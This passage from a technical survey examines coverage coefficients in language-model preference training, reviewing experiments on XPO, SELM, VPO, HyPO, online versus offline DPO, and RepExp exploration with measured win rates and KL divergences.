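The ratio on the right lies between 1 and K, so when K is small, a modest number of samples gives a good estimate at one prompt. But a few saved models are a tiny part of the class in the theorems, so their coverability is only a lower bound on that of the class.

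Chi-square coverage is the average of π/π_ref under π rather than a maximum, but it is hard to estimate by sampling responses from π because a few enormous ratios dominate the average. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed under π with a mean of 10, which is the KL divergence. Since the average of π_ref/π under π is 1, the variance must be 20, and chi-square coverage is e²⁰, or 485 million. Half of this comes from responses with log ratios above 30, which make up about one sample in 260,000. The sampling error grows quickly as π moves away from π_ref. If the KL divergence is 45, a thousand samples typically give an estimate that is too low by a factor of billions.

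The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it is far easier to estimate, and several of the experiments below report it. By Jensen's inequality,

e^{KL(π‖π_ref)} ≤ C(π) ≤ C_∞(π).

A measured KL divergence thus gives a lower limit on both coefficients, but no upper limit.

The feature-based coefficient of Kim and colleagues would be easier to estimate than a density ratio because it compares covariance matrices. However, estimating it requires samples from the optimal policy, and their theory assumes fixed features, while training changes the features of a real network. A coefficient that nobody can measure can still be useful in proofs. For example, *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses coverage to analyze how existing reward models can speed up learning.

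### Exploration bonuses on chat benchmarks

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They ran three iterations with about 20,000 prompts each and used another 8-billion-parameter model as the rater. The baseline was iterative DPO, which is the same procedure without the bonus. XPO scored 2.0 percentage points higher than the baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a reference model. It scored 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts. On grade-school mathematics, XPO scored 76.0%, iterative DPO scored 72.9%, and the starting model scored 73.5%.

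Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can change the win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gain. They report only one model per method. After the first iteration, XPO was slightly behind on both chat benchmarks.

The experiment also departs from the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, and the bonus was zero in the last iteration. To keep training stable, Xie and colleagues limited the log density ratios in the bonus to the range from −500 to 500. A coverability bound based on that range alone would be e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷.

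Zhang and colleagues compared SELM with iterative DPO on two starting models. They used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons, and PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters. For each prompt, PairRM ranked a new response and the two in the dataset, and the learner trained on the best and the worst of the three. Cen and colleagues repeated the setup with VPO on one of the starting models and took the DPO figures from the SELM paper. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the third iteration, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

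| Method | Starting model | Runs behind each figure | Iterative DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | One reported | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | Average of three | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average of three | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B-SFT | One figure reported | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that SELM gained 16.2 and 11.8 points over the starting models, but iterative DPO gained 14.2 and 10.3. On Llama 3, the best baseline was the DPO model from the second iteration, which reached 33.9%, only 0.8 points below SELM. The paper's strongest evidence for sample efficiency comes from Zephyr, where SELM beat a DPO model trained on twice as much data. A very small bonus gave much the same results as DPO, while a large one made SELM less effective.

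Cen and colleagues also trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the rater. VPO's win rate fluctuated more during training than online DPO's but ended higher. In direct comparisons, the larger of two bonuses did better. Cen and colleagues attribute the late gain to better coverage in the collected data, but their evidence is the win rate.

These language-model comparisons all measured performance, not coverage. Together they suggest that exploration has a small benefit, about the size of the variation between training runs. They don't test the case where XPO's theoretical advantage is largest, when π_ref almost never gives a good response. The starting models could already answer ordinary chat prompts, and both methods had only three rounds to find better responses.

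Xie and colleagues evaluated an earlier model from the same pipeline, whose developers had sampled eight responses per prompt and kept the best and the worst. That model scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, while iterative DPO with two responses scored 27.3% and 24.9%. Sampling four times as many responses thus helped on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard. XPO, also with two responses, scored lower than the eight-response model on AlpacaEval and higher on Arena-Hard.

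Simulations can measure regret directly. Cen and colleagues simulated a problem with ten responses and random rewards between 0 and 1. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO had slightly higher regret than a greedy learner for about the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. However, they used β = 1, so the density ratio between the optimal policy and π_ref could not exceed e, or about 2.7. This simulation therefore does not test poor coverage, and neither do those by Wu and colleagues.

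### Fresh responses without new information

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether better coverage explains why online training often works better than offline training. They used four public datasets, on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair instead of human raters.

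The offline learner, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on these pairs. The online learner had the same size and loss function but trained on fresh responses from its current policy. A second preference model, fitted to the original pairs, labeled these responses, so the online learner received no further judgments from the 11-billion-parameter rater. Even so, at the same KL divergence from the starting model, its policies generally had higher win rates than the offline learner's against a fixed strong baseline on 2,048 prompts. Their peak win rates were also higher on all four datasets.

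To isolate coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run and trained offline learners on the shuffled pairs. These learners had the same responses and labels as the online learner in a different order, so the gap should have disappeared if coverage alone explained it. But the shuffled data brought little improvement on most datasets, although the offline learner came close to the online one on general chat. They did not need to measure a coefficient because coverage was equal by construction. They present the results as curves of win rate against KL divergence, pooled over several offline settings.

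This is good evidence against coverage as the whole explanation, but it does not contradict the theorems. The theorems assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss, which does not depend on the order of the data. A neural network trained for a few thousand gradient steps may not reach that minimum. Other results in the paper also suggest that optimization matters. Heavy shuffling reduced performance, but light shuffling did not. With a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response, learners trained on the shuffled data matched the online learner. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, also narrowed the gap between online and shuffled training on two of three tasks.

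Better responses in the dataset did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, the offline learner improved only slightly on its starting model. Datasets with at least one response per pair from the starting model worked better. Coverage is a plausible explanation, because pairs of strong responses contain little evidence about the weaker responses the starting model usually gives. Tang and colleagues similarly suspect that the theory fails to predict the result because it assumes a dataset that covers every response.

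They also used the trained policies to predict which response in each original pair the rater preferred. Offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and online policies no more than about half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Accuracy on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the quality of new responses. In the theoretical bounds, the coverage coefficient has to account for this difference between performance on the dataset and performance on new responses.

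### How large the coefficients can be

Song and colleagues measured the KL divergence in tests of HyPO, their method that combines DPO with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. They trained two Pythia models on the Reddit summarization data, using three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge. The summaries had at most 53 tokens. The table gives means, with standard deviations for the win rates. The last column applies Jensen's inequality to the measured KL divergence.

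| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref | Lower limit on chi-square coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 | 2 × 10²¹ |

HyPO had higher win rates than DPO and stayed closer to π_ref. The difference is clear for the larger model and less certain for the smaller one. When Song and colleagues trained for five passes through the data instead of one, HyPO again stayed closer to π_ref than DPO did. These results support their argument for computing the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, but they provide no evidence about exploration because HyPO collects no new labels.

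A second test compared HyPO with DPO by fine-tuning the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, HyPO only matched the starting model, and DPO scored lower.

The last column of the table also shows how loose a bound can be. If the number of comparisons in a guarantee grows in proportion to C(π), guaranteeing a result as good as the 1.4-billion-parameter HyPO policy would require at least 6 × 10¹¹ comparisons, even before the factors for the policy class and the tolerated error. The learner reached that policy with a dataset many orders of magnitude smaller. The bound may still be tight for the hardest problems that satisfy its assumptions, such as a search among unrelated responses. Many summaries,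 however, differ only in wording, so a judgment about one is informative about the others. A coefficient that accounts for such similarities could be much smaller, but the experiment did not measure one.

### Choosing which responses to check

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) studied exploration with rewards from verifiable tasks rather than preferences. In most of the experiments, a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. Checking answers this way makes coverage easier to measure and separates the number of labels from the number of sampled responses.

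Tuyls and colleagues sample a large pool of responses to each question from a fixed model, then count how many responses a selection method must check to find a correct one. Their method, RepExp, repeatedly picks the response with the highest novelty score relative to those already picked. The score has the same form as the one SpannerSampling uses to decide which pairs to label. It uses the model's last-layer activations as features, averaged over the response's tokens and compressed to 512 numbers. The baseline picks responses at random.

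The baseline's result approximates a coverage coefficient, although Tuyls and colleagues do not describe it this way. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, random picking takes about 1/p checks on average to find a correct answer. A policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the model, gives each of them 1/p times as often as the model does. Its chi-square coverage and L-infinity concentrability therefore both equal 1/p.

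In a protein design test, RepExp took 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible sequence in a pool of 2,048, while random picking took 240.3. The test used scores from a structure-prediction model instead of laboratory tests. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, RepExp improved efficiency by over 50% on four of the five mathematics and coding benchmarks.

Tuyls and colleagues also varied the starting model and the sampling method. The weakest models did no better or did worse with RepExp, while the strongest almost always benefited, probably because their activations represent differences between responses better. Gains were larger on harder questions, up to a factor of three for Phi-4 on the hardest arithmetic puzzles. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, RepExp was three to six times as efficient as random picking under four of five sampling settings.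 It did not help at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses then look novel without being correct.

These results show that exploration can reduce the number of labels well below a density-ratio coefficient when the features are informative, but not that it reduces the number of samples. RepExp chooses from responses the model has already generated, so a correct response must be among them, and Tuyls and colleagues note that the method is no more efficient in computing time than ordinary sampling. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' lower bound on samples but does not test its exact form.

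They also added the novelty score to the reward during training. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how often at least one of k sampled answers was correct. GRPO did better than the starting model when k was small but worse when k was large. Training with the novelty score (RepExp) largely avoided this loss. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, 80 answers from the RepExp model were as likely to include a correct one as 256 answers from the GRPO model.

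Tuyls and colleagues then calculated how likely the trained models' responses were under the starting model. GRPO's responses were more likely than the starting model's own, while RepExp's were less likely. This likelihood is a proxy for coverage because it is only the denominator of the density ratio. A response that is rare under both models may still have a small ratio. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without verifiable rewards, where a novel response may score well only because it exploits an error in the reward model.
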